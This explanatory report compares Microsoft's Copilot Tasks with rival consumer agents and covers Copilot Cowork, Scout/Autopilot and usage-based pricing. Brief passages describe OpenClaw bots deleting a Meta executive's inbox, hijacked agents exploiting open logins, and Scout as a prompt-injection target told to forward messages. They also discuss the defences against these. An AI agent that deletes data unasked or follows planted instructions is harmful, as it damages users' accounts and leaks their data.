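What happened to scheduled tasks is less clear. Microsoft said it would move "other content you've created with Copilot", but that doesn't clearly cover an instruction to check email every evening, saved preferences or sign-in cookies. It also warned that some features might be temporarily unavailable during the rollout. Anyone with a task running in August would have needed to check afterwards that it still ran.

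On that page, Microsoft said chat would remain free within limits, but advised people who wanted to "tackle complex multi-step tasks" to buy a Microsoft 365 subscription. This was the closest it came to discussing Tasks there.

The merger also prepared for a larger redesign, which Microsoft showed on 25 September. *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (Foley, 2026) describes a single app with tabs for modes including chat, Cowork and coding. Microsoft was aiming the app mainly at business customers, according to *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026).

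Microsoft had commercial reasons to combine the apps. The Next Web cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that the consumer app had about 38.5 million monthly users, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT. The workplace version had 30 million paid seats in July. Jacob Andreou, who took over Copilot in March, told staff that the app had to earn "the right to exist" in customers' lives.

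Some accounts of the merger, such as Collab365's *Microsoft will fold every Copilot product into one app this August* (2026), also cite figures from an internal memo about how few customers pay for Copilot. These figures are second-hand, and Sensor Tower's estimate is more relevant to a consumer product.

### Is Copilot Tasks still available?

Tasks still officially exists. Microsoft's undated support article on it still describes it as a preview, and it was not on the list of features that Microsoft retired in August.

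But Microsoft has stopped listing Tasks where a customer would look. The October table of subscription features omits Tasks but includes "Cowork (in preview)". In November, the product menu above *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) listed Cowork, Autopilot and Code, but not Tasks.

The personal version of Cowork has most likely replaced Tasks. Microsoft doesn't say so in its help page for Cowork, but the wording that page shares with the article on Tasks seems to have been adapted from the article. The article contains the warning "Tasks may interact with websites", and the Cowork page has the odd phrase "Cowork interactions may interact with websites", as if somebody had replaced one name with the other.

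Shared text doesn't prove that Tasks and Cowork share software, and some details differ. Microsoft's Cowork page doesn't mention the stored cookies or the memory that Tasks uses. Cowork can't delete files in OneDrive, while Tasks apparently can with approval.

If Cowork is the replacement, some people have lost access. Cowork requires a Microsoft 365 subscription, and the Personal and Family plans don't include it. Ali and Cen would have to move to a more expensive plan. The preview has also reached Canada, but Microsoft doesn't yet offer it to consumers in other countries.

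Two features with similar names can make it seem that Tasks is still available. In May, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the workplace app was getting a "Tasks" tab, which lists work in progress and is unrelated to the consumer agent. Cowork's "My tasks" view shows the user's conversations with Cowork, including scheduled ones.

### Limits by plan in October 2026

Microsoft's October table gives usage limits in words instead of numbers. These rows matter most to someone choosing a plan because of its agent.

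| Feature | Personal | Family | Premium | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive |
| Researcher and Analyst | Not available | Not available | Extensive | Extensive |
| Cowork (preview, US and Canada) | Not available | Not available | Limited | Highest |

Pro is the newest plan and costs $99.99 a month. Premium costs $19.99 a month or $199.99 a year. Microsoft offers no annual price for Pro, so a year of it costs about $1,200, six times Premium's annual price.

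The main benefits of Pro are more use of Copilot and 5 TB of storage instead of 2 TB. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Pro vs Premium* (2026) criticizes Microsoft for not defining "highest" as a number of requests, credits or hours. It recommends Pro only to people who regularly reach Premium's limits, which is sensible advice for users of the agent too. The difference between "limited" and "highest" could be large, but buyers can't tell beforehand. Pro is a monthly plan, so they can at least try it for a month.

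Microsoft measures usage by feature limits, which cap how many times a subscriber can use one feature in a given period, and by AI credits, a monthly allowance shared across several apps. Either can change when Microsoft introduces new AI models or when its systems are busy. Microsoft doesn't specify which applies to Cowork, though the wording in the table suggests a feature limit.

Only the subscription owner gets the AI features, so on a Premium plan shared by six people, the other five can't use the agent. Microsoft plans to let households on Family and Premium plans share one allowance, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (2026), but it hasn't said how large the allowance will be or when sharing will start. If the allowance covers Cowork, one person's nightly task could use it up for everyone.

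### How much of the limit a nightly task uses

Microsoft doesn't say, in its support article on Tasks or on its page about limits, whether it counts every run of a recurring task or only the user's original request. A task that runs every evening could therefore count as about 30 uses a month or as a single use.

The first two caps in the table are the old Premium figures, which probably never applied to Tasks but give a sense of scale. The third is hypothetical.

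| Cap | If every run counts | If only the request counts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 a month | The task stops after 25 nights | It uses 1 of 25 |
| 10 a month | The task stops after 10 nights | It uses 1 of 10 |
| 7 a week | The task runs every night, with nothing left over | It uses 1 of 7 |

Microsoft's launch examples also include a flat search every Friday and a briefing every Monday. Someone who used both along with the nightly email review would have nine runs a week and reach a cap of 25 in under three weeks. If the agent checked listings for the car search once an hour and each check counted as a run, 25 runs would last about a day.

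Each run of a recurring task probably counts toward the usage limit, because it uses roughly as much computing as a new request. At 67 cents a run, a nightly task would use up the $19.99 that a Premium subscriber pays each month, leaving nothing for the Office apps or storage. If only the original request counted, a subscriber could run an expensive task every day while using just one request from the limit.

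Subscribers can check their limits under "Services & subscriptions" in their Microsoft account. Comparing the figures before and after a scheduled run may show how much of their allowance, if any, the run used.

Microsoft also doesn't explain what happens to a scheduled task once its owner reaches a usage limit. It says it notifies people who reach one, but someone who relies on the nightly review may not connect the notice with the missing report, and could assume that no urgent email had arrived. If the limit then failed to reset, as happened to Ali, Cen and Noss, the review could be missing for weeks.

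## Rival consumer agents in early 2026

Copilot Tasks had many competitors at launch, and press reports compared it with different products. Thurrott mentioned ChatGPT and Gemini. Windows Report's *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Tasks to Turn AI Into an Autonomous Digital Worker* (2026) listed OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity Computer, and suggested OpenClaw as an open-source alternative. But OpenAI and Anthropic built Codex and Claude Code for programmers, so ChatGPT's agent mode and Claude Cowork are fairer comparisons for an agent that handles everyday chores such as booking plumbers.

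These agents differ mainly in where they work. Some rivals use the user's own browser or files instead of a remote computer. The AI model usually runs on a company's servers either way, so even an agent on the user's laptop sends much of what it reads to those servers.

### Four commercial rivals

ChatGPT agent is the closest match to Copilot Tasks. OpenAI launched it on 17 July 2025 by merging two products: Operator, which clicked through websites, and deep research, which wrote long reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it had a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text-only browser for simpler lookups and a terminal for running commands. It could read a user's Gmail through a connector, but it could change things there only if the user signed in through its browser. It could also repeat a finished job on a schedule.

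OpenAI was stricter than Microsoft about some actions. It trained its agent to refuse bank transfers and required users to watch while the agent did certain critical tasks, such as sending email. Microsoft asks users to approve emails, though they may be able to do so in advance for scheduled tasks.

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026, after programmers started using Claude Code for many tasks other than programming. Users give Claude access to a folder on their computer, where it can read, edit and create files. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) suggests tidying a Downloads folder or turning screenshots of expenses into a spreadsheet. Claude needs a browser extension, Claude in Chrome, to use websites.

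At first Cowork was available only to Mac users on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026). Four days later Anthropic opened it to Pro subscribers, who pay $20, according to *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026). A Windows version followed on 10 February.

Google's auto browse, which 9to5Google (2026) reported on 28 January, runs in the user's own Chrome browser. The agent works in new tabs marked with an icon while the user does something else, according to *Google begins rolling out Chrome's "Auto Browse" AI agent today*. With permission, it can sign in to websites using passwords saved in Google Password Manager. It pauses before actions such as buying something or posting on social media, and either asks for confirmation or has the user finish the job,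 according to Google's *The new era of browsing*. One of Google's pictures shows an Expedia booking with a panel prompting the user to "Take over task".

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched Perplexity Computer on 25 February, one day before Copilot Tasks. *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026) called it "OpenClaw-like". It runs in the cloud and uses 19 AI models, according to *Perplexity’s new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models* (Fernholz, 2026). It divides a job among several "sub-agents" that can work at the same time. Each task has its own isolated environment with a browser and a file system, according to *Perplexity Unveils AI System Built to Run Entire Workflows* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

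### Setting up OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is a free program that developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It became a sensation in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server. The user gives it orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can browse the web, change files and run commands.

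OpenClaw needed the technical setup that Tasks avoids. A typical installation involved these steps:

1. Install Node.js, which runs programs written in JavaScript.
2. Type commands into a terminal to install OpenClaw and keep it running in the background.
3. Choose an AI model and give OpenClaw a way to pay for it, often an access key billed by use.
4. Connect a messaging app.
5. Decide which files, accounts and commands the agent may use.

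Windows users first had to set up WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. PixelMind AI still gave that advice in May 2026.

*Set Up OpenClaw as Your Personal AI Agent in 2026* (2026) promises a working agent in under 15 minutes. That seems realistic for someone who has used a terminal before. One self-described "total non technical beginner" quoted on OpenClaw's website was still going at two in the morning and enjoying it.

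The fifth step is the hardest to get right and isn't really technical. Microsoft limits what Copilot users can connect, while an OpenClaw user can give the agent access to the whole computer.

### The products compared

The table gives the position at the end of February 2026. Prices are for the United States.

| Agent | Where it works | What it can reach | Setup | When it asks permission | Who could use it |
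|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Tasks | Microsoft's cloud | Websites; linked email, calendar and cloud storage | Link accounts | Before spending money, sending messages and other "meaningful actions" | A small preview group; no price announced |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's cloud | Websites; uploaded files; information from linked apps | Select agent mode; sign in to sites when needed | Before purchases and similar actions; user must watch some tasks | Plus (about $20 a month), Pro ($200) and organisations |
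| Claude Cowork | User's Mac or Windows PC | Chosen folders; linked apps; websites through an extension | Install the desktop app; choose folders | Before "significant actions" | All paid plans, from $20 a month |
| Auto browse | User's Chrome browser | Websites; Google apps such as Gmail; saved passwords if allowed | Little for an existing Chrome user | Before purchases, social media posts and use of passwords | US subscribers to AI Pro (about $20 a month) or AI Ultra (about $250) |
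| Perplexity Computer | Perplexity's cloud | Websites; files in its own workspace; linked tools | Open it on the web; link tools | Unclear, though users could cap spending on credits | Max subscribers, $200 a month |
| OpenClaw | User's computer or a rented server | Potentially everything on that computer | Terminal installation, AI model and messaging app | Depends on the setup; may stop for passwords or payment details | Anyone; free apart from the AI model |

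Subscriptions that cost about $20 a month differed greatly in how much use they allowed. ChatGPT Plus included 40 agent messages a month, while Google allowed AI Pro subscribers 20 auto browse tasks a day, or about 600 a month. Messages and tasks aren't quite equivalent, but the gap is still large. Google may have been able to afford the higher limit partly because the browser runs on the customer's computer.

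OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says each run of a recurring task counts towards the limit, so a nightly email review would have used about 30 of a Plus subscriber's 40 monthly messages. Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot Tasks counts each run in the same way.

Perplexity measured use in credits. Max subscribers got 10,000 a month, plus a one-time bonus of 20,000 that expired after 30 days, according to Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Computer Unveiled* (2026). Someone judging the plan by their first month could therefore have had three times as many credits as in later months.

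### Files, logins and mistakes

An agent on the user's computer can work with files the user has never uploaded. Someone with three years of receipts on a laptop can point Cowork to the folder, but would have to upload the receipts first to use a cloud agent. Uploading a few files takes little effort, but uploading the contents of a disorganised hard disk may be more work than the chore.

Cloud agents are easier to start using than local ones. *Cloud-native Agents Beat Local VMs*, from the investment research firm Sacra, argues that Perplexity removed much of the work of running an agent by offering Computer on the web. This argument is good for online chores, such as watching car listings, but weaker for chores that involve files on a laptop. Some OpenClaw users keep their agent running all day on a spare machine, such as a Mac mini or a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists.

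Chrome's auto browse works in the user's own browser, so it can normally use sites where they are already signed in, such as their energy supplier's. A cloud agent needs a new login. ChatGPT agent kept that login for as long as the website allowed, without Copilot's 30-day maximum.

Auto browse and Claude in Chrome may also have a stronger legal position than Copilot Tasks, because the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity concerned an agent on the user's own computer.

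Existing logins are convenient, but they also increase the damage a hijacked agent could do. A browser often has open sessions for email, shopping and banking, and the agent could try to use any of them. A cloud agent can reach only the accounts the user has connected or signed in to in the cloud. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent users a single control that deleted all browsing data and logged the agent out of every site, which is sensible to use after a sensitive task.

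For local files, the risk depends on how much of the computer the agent can access. Anthropic warns that Cowork can delete files if instructed to, and that Claude may misread an instruction. Cowork runs in an isolated virtual machine on the user's computer, according to Sacra, and can access only the folders the user chooses. A user could therefore copy the receipts into a new folder and let Claude reorganise the copies. OpenClaw can also run in a sandbox, an area isolated from the rest of the computer, but its users can choose to give it full access instead.

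Running an agent in the cloud instead of on the user's computer does not protect online accounts. OpenClaw bots deleted a Meta executive's inbox, and a cloud agent with permission to delete messages could do the same. For most of Microsoft's example chores, an agent's permissions matter more than where its browser runs.

A prepaid card limits how much any of these agents can spend, even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or someone hijacks it. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a friend of the writer who planned to give an OpenClaw agent a card with a $100 limit.

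### Booking a plumber in three ways

Google said its testers had used auto browse to get quotes from plumbers, and Microsoft's launch examples also include booking a plumber. Neither company published a full record of an agent doing the task, so the following accounts are reconstructions.

Suppose a user has a slow leak in a pipe under the kitchen sink and wants a plumber this week for less than $250. Two well-rated local firms have quote forms on their websites, and a third takes enquiries by email.

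Copilot Tasks runs on a remote computer, where it searches for plumbing firms and reads their reviews in a cloud browser. It asks for approval to give the two websites the user's name, address and phone number, and to email the third firm from the user's Outlook account. The user can then shut the laptop. If Copilot keeps the task open, or the user schedules a second run, it can find the replies in the inbox that afternoon, compare them with the free times in the calendar, and ask which plumber to book. The weak point is that the photo of the leak is on the user's phone, and a firm may not give a price without it.

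**Auto browse** works in the user's own Chrome, where it opens the firms' websites in marked tabs and fills in the forms. If the user has an account with a site that compares tradespeople, the agent can use it without a new login and may get some prices immediately. It can also draft the email in Gmail. But the other firms will reply after the agent has finished, and Google's launch page doesn't describe a way to schedule the agent to check back. The user would probably have to start a second task in the evening to collect the quotes and make the booking.

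**Claude Cowork** runs on the user's computer. The user puts the photo in a folder with last year's plumbing invoice and the home insurance policy, and Claude uses them to write an accurate description of the problem. It might also find that the policy covers leaks but requires an approved plumber. The other two agents could find this only if the user had put the policy somewhere they could read it. Claude then contacts the firms through the Chrome extension and puts their replies in a spreadsheet. The computer has to stay on while Claude works, and Claude can search only the documents the user included.

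Copilot's design is the best of the three for tasks that involve waiting. Most of the time between a leak and a plumber's visit is spent waiting for replies, so this is an advantage, provided that Copilot does keep checking for them. Auto browse would probably be quickest if a website could show prices and free appointments immediately. Cowork makes the most sense when the paperwork affects the decision.

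All three agents could still choose the wrong plumber. If one firm quotes $120 but adds an $80 call-out fee, and another quotes $170 with everything included, the first looks $50 cheaper but costs $30 more. The agent needs to ask about the fee, wherever its browser runs. It also can't do much with a firm that only takes enquiries by phone, unless the user makes the call.

### Was Microsoft late?

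The launch dates support the claim that Microsoft was late, but only against OpenAI.

| Date | Launch |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator |
| 4 April 2025 | Microsoft's consumer Copilot Actions |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent |
| November 2025 | OpenClaw, under an earlier name |
| 12 January 2026 | Claude Cowork |
| 28 January 2026 | Auto browse |
| 25 February 2026 | Perplexity Computer |
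| 26 February 2026 | Copilot Tasks |

ChatGPT agent had its own computer, connectors, recurring jobs and document creation just over seven months before Microsoft announced Copilot Tasks with the same combination of features.

On the other hand, Microsoft had introduced Actions more than three months before ChatGPT agent. It was early to offer an agent that could use a browser, though later than Operator, but slow to add the schedules and connectors that make such an agent useful in the background. Copilot Tasks launched 45 days after Cowork and 29 days after auto browse, but these gaps are too short to mean much because product plans usually take longer.

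Microsoft was also somewhat later than the launch dates suggest, because hardly anyone could use Tasks on its first day. Anthropic opened Cowork to its $20 subscribers within four days of launch and to Windows users within a month. The first dated sign of a wider Tasks preview is from May, so for ordinary customers the delay after ChatGPT agent was closer to ten months than seven.

OpenAI gained little from being early. ChatGPT agent peaked at four million weekly paying users, about 11% of ChatGPT's subscribers at the time, and fell below one million within months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which cites The Information. Some subscribers didn't know the agent existed, and others couldn't work out what to do with it. It was also slow and sometimes unreliable, and it raised security concerns.

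Microsoft therefore had a chance to learn from OpenAI's mistakes. Its launch post lists a dozen specific chores, which should help people understand what the agent is for. Microsoft did less to make people aware of the agent, and the similarity to Copilot Actions can't have helped.

### Windows and Office against a small following

Microsoft's best asset was its existing customers. It could offer Copilot to Windows users, many of whom already paid for Word, Excel and Outlook. An agent that read an Outlook calendar and produced a PowerPoint file saved them a lot of copying between apps.

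Tasks had less of a technical advantage over these products than one might expect. ChatGPT agent could also make editable slides and spreadsheets, and at its launch OpenAI reported that it scored 45.5% on a spreadsheet-editing benchmark, compared with 20.0% for Copilot in Excel. Google had a similar advantage with people who use Chrome and Gmail.

Copilot also had far fewer consumers. The figures below count people in different ways, so only the large differences mean anything.

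| Product | Users | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot app | About 38.5 million a month | Sensor Tower estimate, cited by The Next Web in 2026 |
| Perplexity | About 100 million a month | Sacra, April 2026 |
| ChatGPT | About 1 billion a month | Sacra, April 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI, 29 September 2026 |

Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (2026) gives the Perplexity figure and the lower ChatGPT figure, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the higher ChatGPT figure. On these numbers, ChatGPT had about 31 times as many weekly users as Copilot had monthly users. The Copilot estimate may miss some people who use it through Windows or the Edge browser, but counting them is unlikely to close a gap this large.

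A large user base doesn't guarantee many agent users, though. At its reported low, ChatGPT agent had under one million weekly users, a tiny fraction of everyone who used ChatGPT. If one in twenty Copilot users had tried Tasks, it would have had nearly two million users, but Microsoft has not published how many people tried it.

Microsoft also stood to gain something if its own customers chose ChatGPT from OpenAI, its biggest rival. It held 27% of OpenAI's commercial business, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

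### The rivals by December 2026

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), its replacement, ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July and can work on a job for hours in the cloud or use local files through the desktop app. The desktop version is also available to free users, whereas the personal version of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork requires at least a Premium subscription.

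The change made the agent less useful for some people at first, because Work's cloud browser could only use public websites that needed no login or payment. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, subscribers asked OpenAI to bring the old agent back. One had watched Work open LinkedIn and then stop at the login page. OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user types the password into the form, and OpenAI says the model never sees it.

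OpenAI has since gone further with "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer. It introduced them on 29 September for some of its more expensive plans and a month later began letting US Pro subscribers text their dot from a phone, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

Anthropic has taken Claude Cowork out of preview and now promotes it heavily to companies. Microsoft became a customer as well as a competitor. Neowin's *Microsoft's new Copilot Cowork moves beyond chat to execute real-world tasks* (2026) reported in March that Microsoft had built Copilot Cowork on the technology behind Claude Cowork. Google doesn't appear to have renamed or withdrawn auto browse.

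Perplexity has expanded Computer from the cloud to customers' own machines. It first added Personal Computer, which can run around the clock on a dedicated Mac mini and asks for approval before sensitive steps, according to TestingCatalog. Mac users can now also run some tasks entirely on their Macs or split them between the Mac and the cloud, according to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes*.

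OpenClaw has become much easier to install. It now runs directly on Windows, has apps for iPhone and Android, and installs Node.js automatically. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, but an independent non-profit foundation looks after the project and still offers the software for free.

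## Copilot Cowork and Autopilot, Microsoft's agents for work

Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, a background agent for organisations, on 9 March 2026, eleven days after Copilot Tasks. An employee describes a task, such as preparing for a customer meeting, and Cowork plans it and carries it out in Microsoft's cloud. In June Microsoft introduced a more independent agent, now called Autopilot, which can find work to do without a new request.

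Copilot Cowork is partly built on Anthropic's technology. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork*, the company integrated "the technology behind Claude Cowork" into Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it didn't say which parts it used. Claude Cowork runs on the user's computer, as VentureBeat pointed out, so Microsoft must have changed at least the part that accesses the user's files.

Microsoft had reason to hurry because its shares had fallen more than 14% since Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January, according to Fortune (2026). Investors worried that companies with AI agents would need less traditional software, and Claude Cowork had caused some of that worry. Microsoft responded by selling its customers a version of Claude Cowork.

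### What Cowork does with a request

In one of Microsoft's examples, Cowork helps an employee with a crowded calendar. It reads their Outlook schedule, asks what they want to prioritise, and points out conflicts and meetings of little value. It then proposes changes. Once the employee approves them, it accepts, declines or moves the meetings and blocks out time for focused work.

To prepare for a customer meeting, Cowork looks through emails, files and earlier meetings, then produces a briefing document, analysis and a slide deck. It also schedules preparation time and drafts a status email for the customer. Microsoft calls this use of an organisation's information "grounding". A system named Work IQ finds the relevant material, which is hard when one customer's name appears in thousands of messages.

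Cowork shows its progress at checkpoints, where the employee can change the plan or pause it. During the preview, it needed explicit approval for actions such as sending emails or Teams messages, changing meetings, and editing or moving files, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026).

With that notice, dated 30 March, Microsoft opened Cowork to organisations in Frontier, its early-access programme. Before then, only a limited set of customers could test it. Cowork became generally available on 16 June, 99 days after Microsoft first announced it.

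In the Frontier preview, Cowork was on by default for eligible organisations outside the European Union. Those in the EU had to enable it themselves because of Microsoft's rules on keeping European data within Europe. At general availability, Microsoft turned it off by default everywhere and gave administrators more control, requiring them to decide who could use it and how much they could spend. Microsoft probably made the change because it started charging for each task on the same day.

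### Cowork and Tasks compared

The table compares the workplace version of Cowork with Copilot Tasks. The personal version of Cowork has different rules and limits.

| | Copilot Tasks | Copilot Cowork for organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Consumers with access to the preview | Employees with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, if an administrator allows it |
| Data | Websites and the personal accounts a user links | Work email, meetings, messages and files that the employee may already open |
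| Browser | Runs in Microsoft's cloud | From June, the employee's own Edge browser, in early access |
| Models | Microsoft hasn't named any | Anthropic's at general availability; a choice of OpenAI's and Anthropic's by November |
| Approvals | Payments, personal details, messages, account changes and sensitive submissions | Messages, meeting changes and file changes, among others |
| Records | A task history for the user | Audit logs and other records for the organisation |
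| Billing | No separate price; usage limits | A monthly licence plus a charge for each task |

Microsoft described Tasks as "designed for everyone, not just developers or enterprises", and its users decide what to connect. At work, the employer makes most of these decisions. Cowork follows the permissions in Microsoft 365, so it shouldn't open a file that the employee can't. This protects the company only if its permissions are right. If somebody has accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with all staff, Cowork could find it for any of them.

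The two lists of approvals differ because the work differs. Office workers rarely use Cowork for purchases like pizza, but moving a meeting can waste ten people's morning. Cowork's calendar approvals would also help in the syllabus example, because Microsoft shows an employee approving even private blocks of time beforehand.

Tasks' browser was better suited to background work than Cowork's. Microsoft says Cowork's tasks keep running when the laptop is off, but a step that needs the employee's local browser presumably has to wait until the laptop is on again.

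Audit records are a larger difference. If Copilot Tasks sends the wrong message, only the user can investigate, and they may not have noticed. Cowork's prompts, responses and files go through the organisation's existing compliance systems. Administrators can check the audit log, and lawyers can use a tool called eDiscovery to search the material for a court case. Employers may therefore be able to read what their employees ask Cowork to do.

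Records help only after a mistake has happened. Data loss prevention, which can block an employee or agent from sending confidential material outside the company, was still "coming soon" for Cowork when it became generally available.

### Paying with Copilot Credits

A company needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence for each Cowork user, at $30 a month, and then pays for the work Cowork does, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) explained. Microsoft measures that work in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* lists four things that determine the price of a task:

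- which AI model it uses, and how much;
- how much information it retrieves from the organisation's data;
- how many times it uses other tools;
- how long it runs.

A company can pay for credits as it uses them or commit to a volume in advance for a discount. Administrators can use budgets, alerts and hard caps to control a team's spending, and an employee who runs out of credits can request more from inside Cowork. At first, employees couldn't see the price of each task. Microsoft planned to add that display after general availability.

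HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork Pricing* estimates that a light task costs $1 to $3, a medium one $4 to $7 and a heavy one over $7. A light task uses a few sources and produces at most one output. A heavy one combines many sources, needs a lot of reasoning and produces many outputs. In the futurework.blog trial, building an agent took fewer than 1,000 credits, or less than $10.

The next table shows the monthly charge, excluding the $30 licence, for an employee who gives Cowork one task on each of 21 working days.

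| Type of task | Price per task | 21 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Light | $1–3 | $21–63 |
| Medium | $4–7 | $84–147 |
| Heavy | Over $7 | Over $147 |

Microsoft's own estimates assumed that Cowork was using Claude Opus 4.8. A cheaper model, such as Microsoft's planned Cowork 1, would lower the bill.

The system covered only Cowork and the Work IQ API, which lets other software use the same retrieval system, when Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* described it. Microsoft said it would add more services. Millward (2026) reports in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Microsoft also turned usage-based billing on by default from 2 November for eligible services under its Copilot licences for small and midsize businesses. Small firms often have no full-time administrator, so they would do well to set a spending cap.

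The new Copilot app may recommend moving a complicated question from Chat to Cowork. Microsoft includes Chat in the monthly licence but charges extra for Cowork, so an employee who accepts the suggestion uses credits that the company pays for.

### Why a flat price is difficult

Microsoft says long-running agents need "significant compute resources". Part of the reason is that the model receives the record of the job at every step, and that record keeps getting longer.

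Suppose each step adds *k* tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. If the model reads the whole record every time, a job with *n* steps requires it to read

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 420,000 tokens over a 20-step job. Over a 100-step job it reads 10.1 million, about 24 times as many for five times the steps. Real products reduce this by shortening the record or storing the model's earlier processing for reuse. Microsoft hasn't published figures for Cowork, but a job's cost can easily grow faster than its number of steps.

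Agent use also varies more than chatbot use. Chatbot users have to type each question and read the answer, which limits how much they can use the chatbot in a day. An agent works while its user does something else, and Microsoft advertised that it is "easy to have a dozen tasks in flight at once".

If ten of a company's 100 employees each run one medium task every working day and the rest run none, their tasks cost $840 to $1,470 a month at the estimated prices, or about $8 to $15 when averaged over all 100 employees. Microsoft could offer a flat $15 monthly add-on for every employee and roughly break even. But if the other 90 start using Cowork as much as their colleagues, the tasks would cost $84 to $147 per employee at the same prices, while the add-on would still bring in $15. These are prices, not Microsoft's costs, so its actual loss would be smaller, but its revenue from the add-on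 still wouldn't rise with use.

Microsoft charges a flat price for the personal version of Cowork and gives Premium subscribers only "limited" use. That isn't surprising, since a light task every night would cost at least $30 a month at workplace prices, more than the Premium subscription itself. In the new app, according to Herrera, both individuals and companies will have to pay by usage for the most autonomous features.

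Microsoft expects costs to fall as models get cheaper, as Cowork gets better at choosing a model for each task, and as it retrieves information more efficiently. If they fall far enough, a flat price may become practical for light tasks. But customers may respond by giving the agent longer jobs.

### Microsoft's adoption and cost figures

At general availability, Microsoft said that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, were using Cowork. It didn't say how many employees at each company used it, or how often, so a company where five people had tried it may count the same as one where thousands used it daily. The figure shows that large companies were interested, but not that they would pay, because preview customers weren't yet paying for each task and organisations that had used Cowork in Frontier wouldn't be billed until 1 July.

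Microsoft also called Cowork the fastest-growing feature in the history of Frontier and said user satisfaction was among the highest for any Copilot product, but gave no growth rate or satisfaction score. Its customer stories give more detail about how people use the agent. One team used it to compare nearly four thousand files from two versions of a product, which Microsoft said would otherwise have taken weeks.

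Microsoft reported that Copilot Cowork was on average 30–40% cheaper per prompt than Claude Cowork. Microsoft employees ran the tests in June 2026, with 125 runs across 12 prompts that involved work data. If they divided the runs about evenly, each prompt ran about five times on each product. Both products used Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Cowork accessed the data through its Microsoft 365 connector.

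Using the same model makes the comparison fairer, because any difference should come from the rest of the software and from the prices. But several choices could have favoured Microsoft:

- Microsoft chose the prompts, and its own retrieval system is designed for Microsoft 365 data.
- It calculated Claude's price from Anthropic's public rates for developers, although many people use Claude Cowork through a subscription.
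- It compared the price of each run without reporting whether the result was any good.

The third matters most to a buyer. If a $3 run produces a usable report 60% of the time and a $4.50 run does so 95% of the time, a usable report costs an average of $5.00 with the first and $4.74 with the second. These success rates are invented, but they show how a product can be a third cheaper per run and still cost more per finished job.

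The comparison also leaves out the monthly licence for Copilot and any subscription to Claude. It went out of date the following month, when Microsoft replaced Claude with GPT-5.6 as Cowork's preferred model.

### Scout, the first Autopilot

On 2 June, two weeks before Cowork became generally available, Microsoft (2026) announced a new category of agents called Autopilots. They are always on, have their own identity, and act "without needing to be prompted each time". The first was Microsoft Scout, which Microsoft built with technology from OpenClaw.

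Scout monitors an employee's email, chats, calendar and files. If a document is due, Scout can block out time to write it. It can also arrange meetings across time zones, prepare material for them, and warn the employee about stalled decisions. According to TestingCatalog, Scout also had a desktop app for Mac and Windows, where users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models and give the agent a personality.

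Scout has its own identity in the form of an account in the company's directory, as an employee does. It appears in internal email and calendar systems like another worker, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Launches AI That Works Like an Executive Assistant* (2026). So if a strange email goes out, the company can see that the agent sent it, instead of finding only the name of the person it works for.

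An agent that reads everything and runs constantly is an attractive target for prompt injection, and nobody can monitor it closely. Microsoft's main defence is to limit Scout to resources and destinations that the organisation has approved, so a hidden instruction to forward messages to an unknown address should fail even if the model follows it. This limit helps less when the approved destinations include outside partners. Microsoft also says its data protection rules apply before Scout sends or writes anything.

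Few people could try Scout, because a user's company had to join Frontier, set a policy in Intune (Microsoft's system for managing devices), and formally opt in. Each user also needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, a product for programmers.

### Autopilot in the new Copilot app

Microsoft changed Scout's name to Autopilot when it presented its new Copilot app on 25 September. Users give the agent a name, a role and a goal, and it works in the cloud with its own memory and workspace (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*). Colleagues can mention it in Teams or Outlook as they would a person. Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, said that autonomy and flexibility make such agents both excellent and "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

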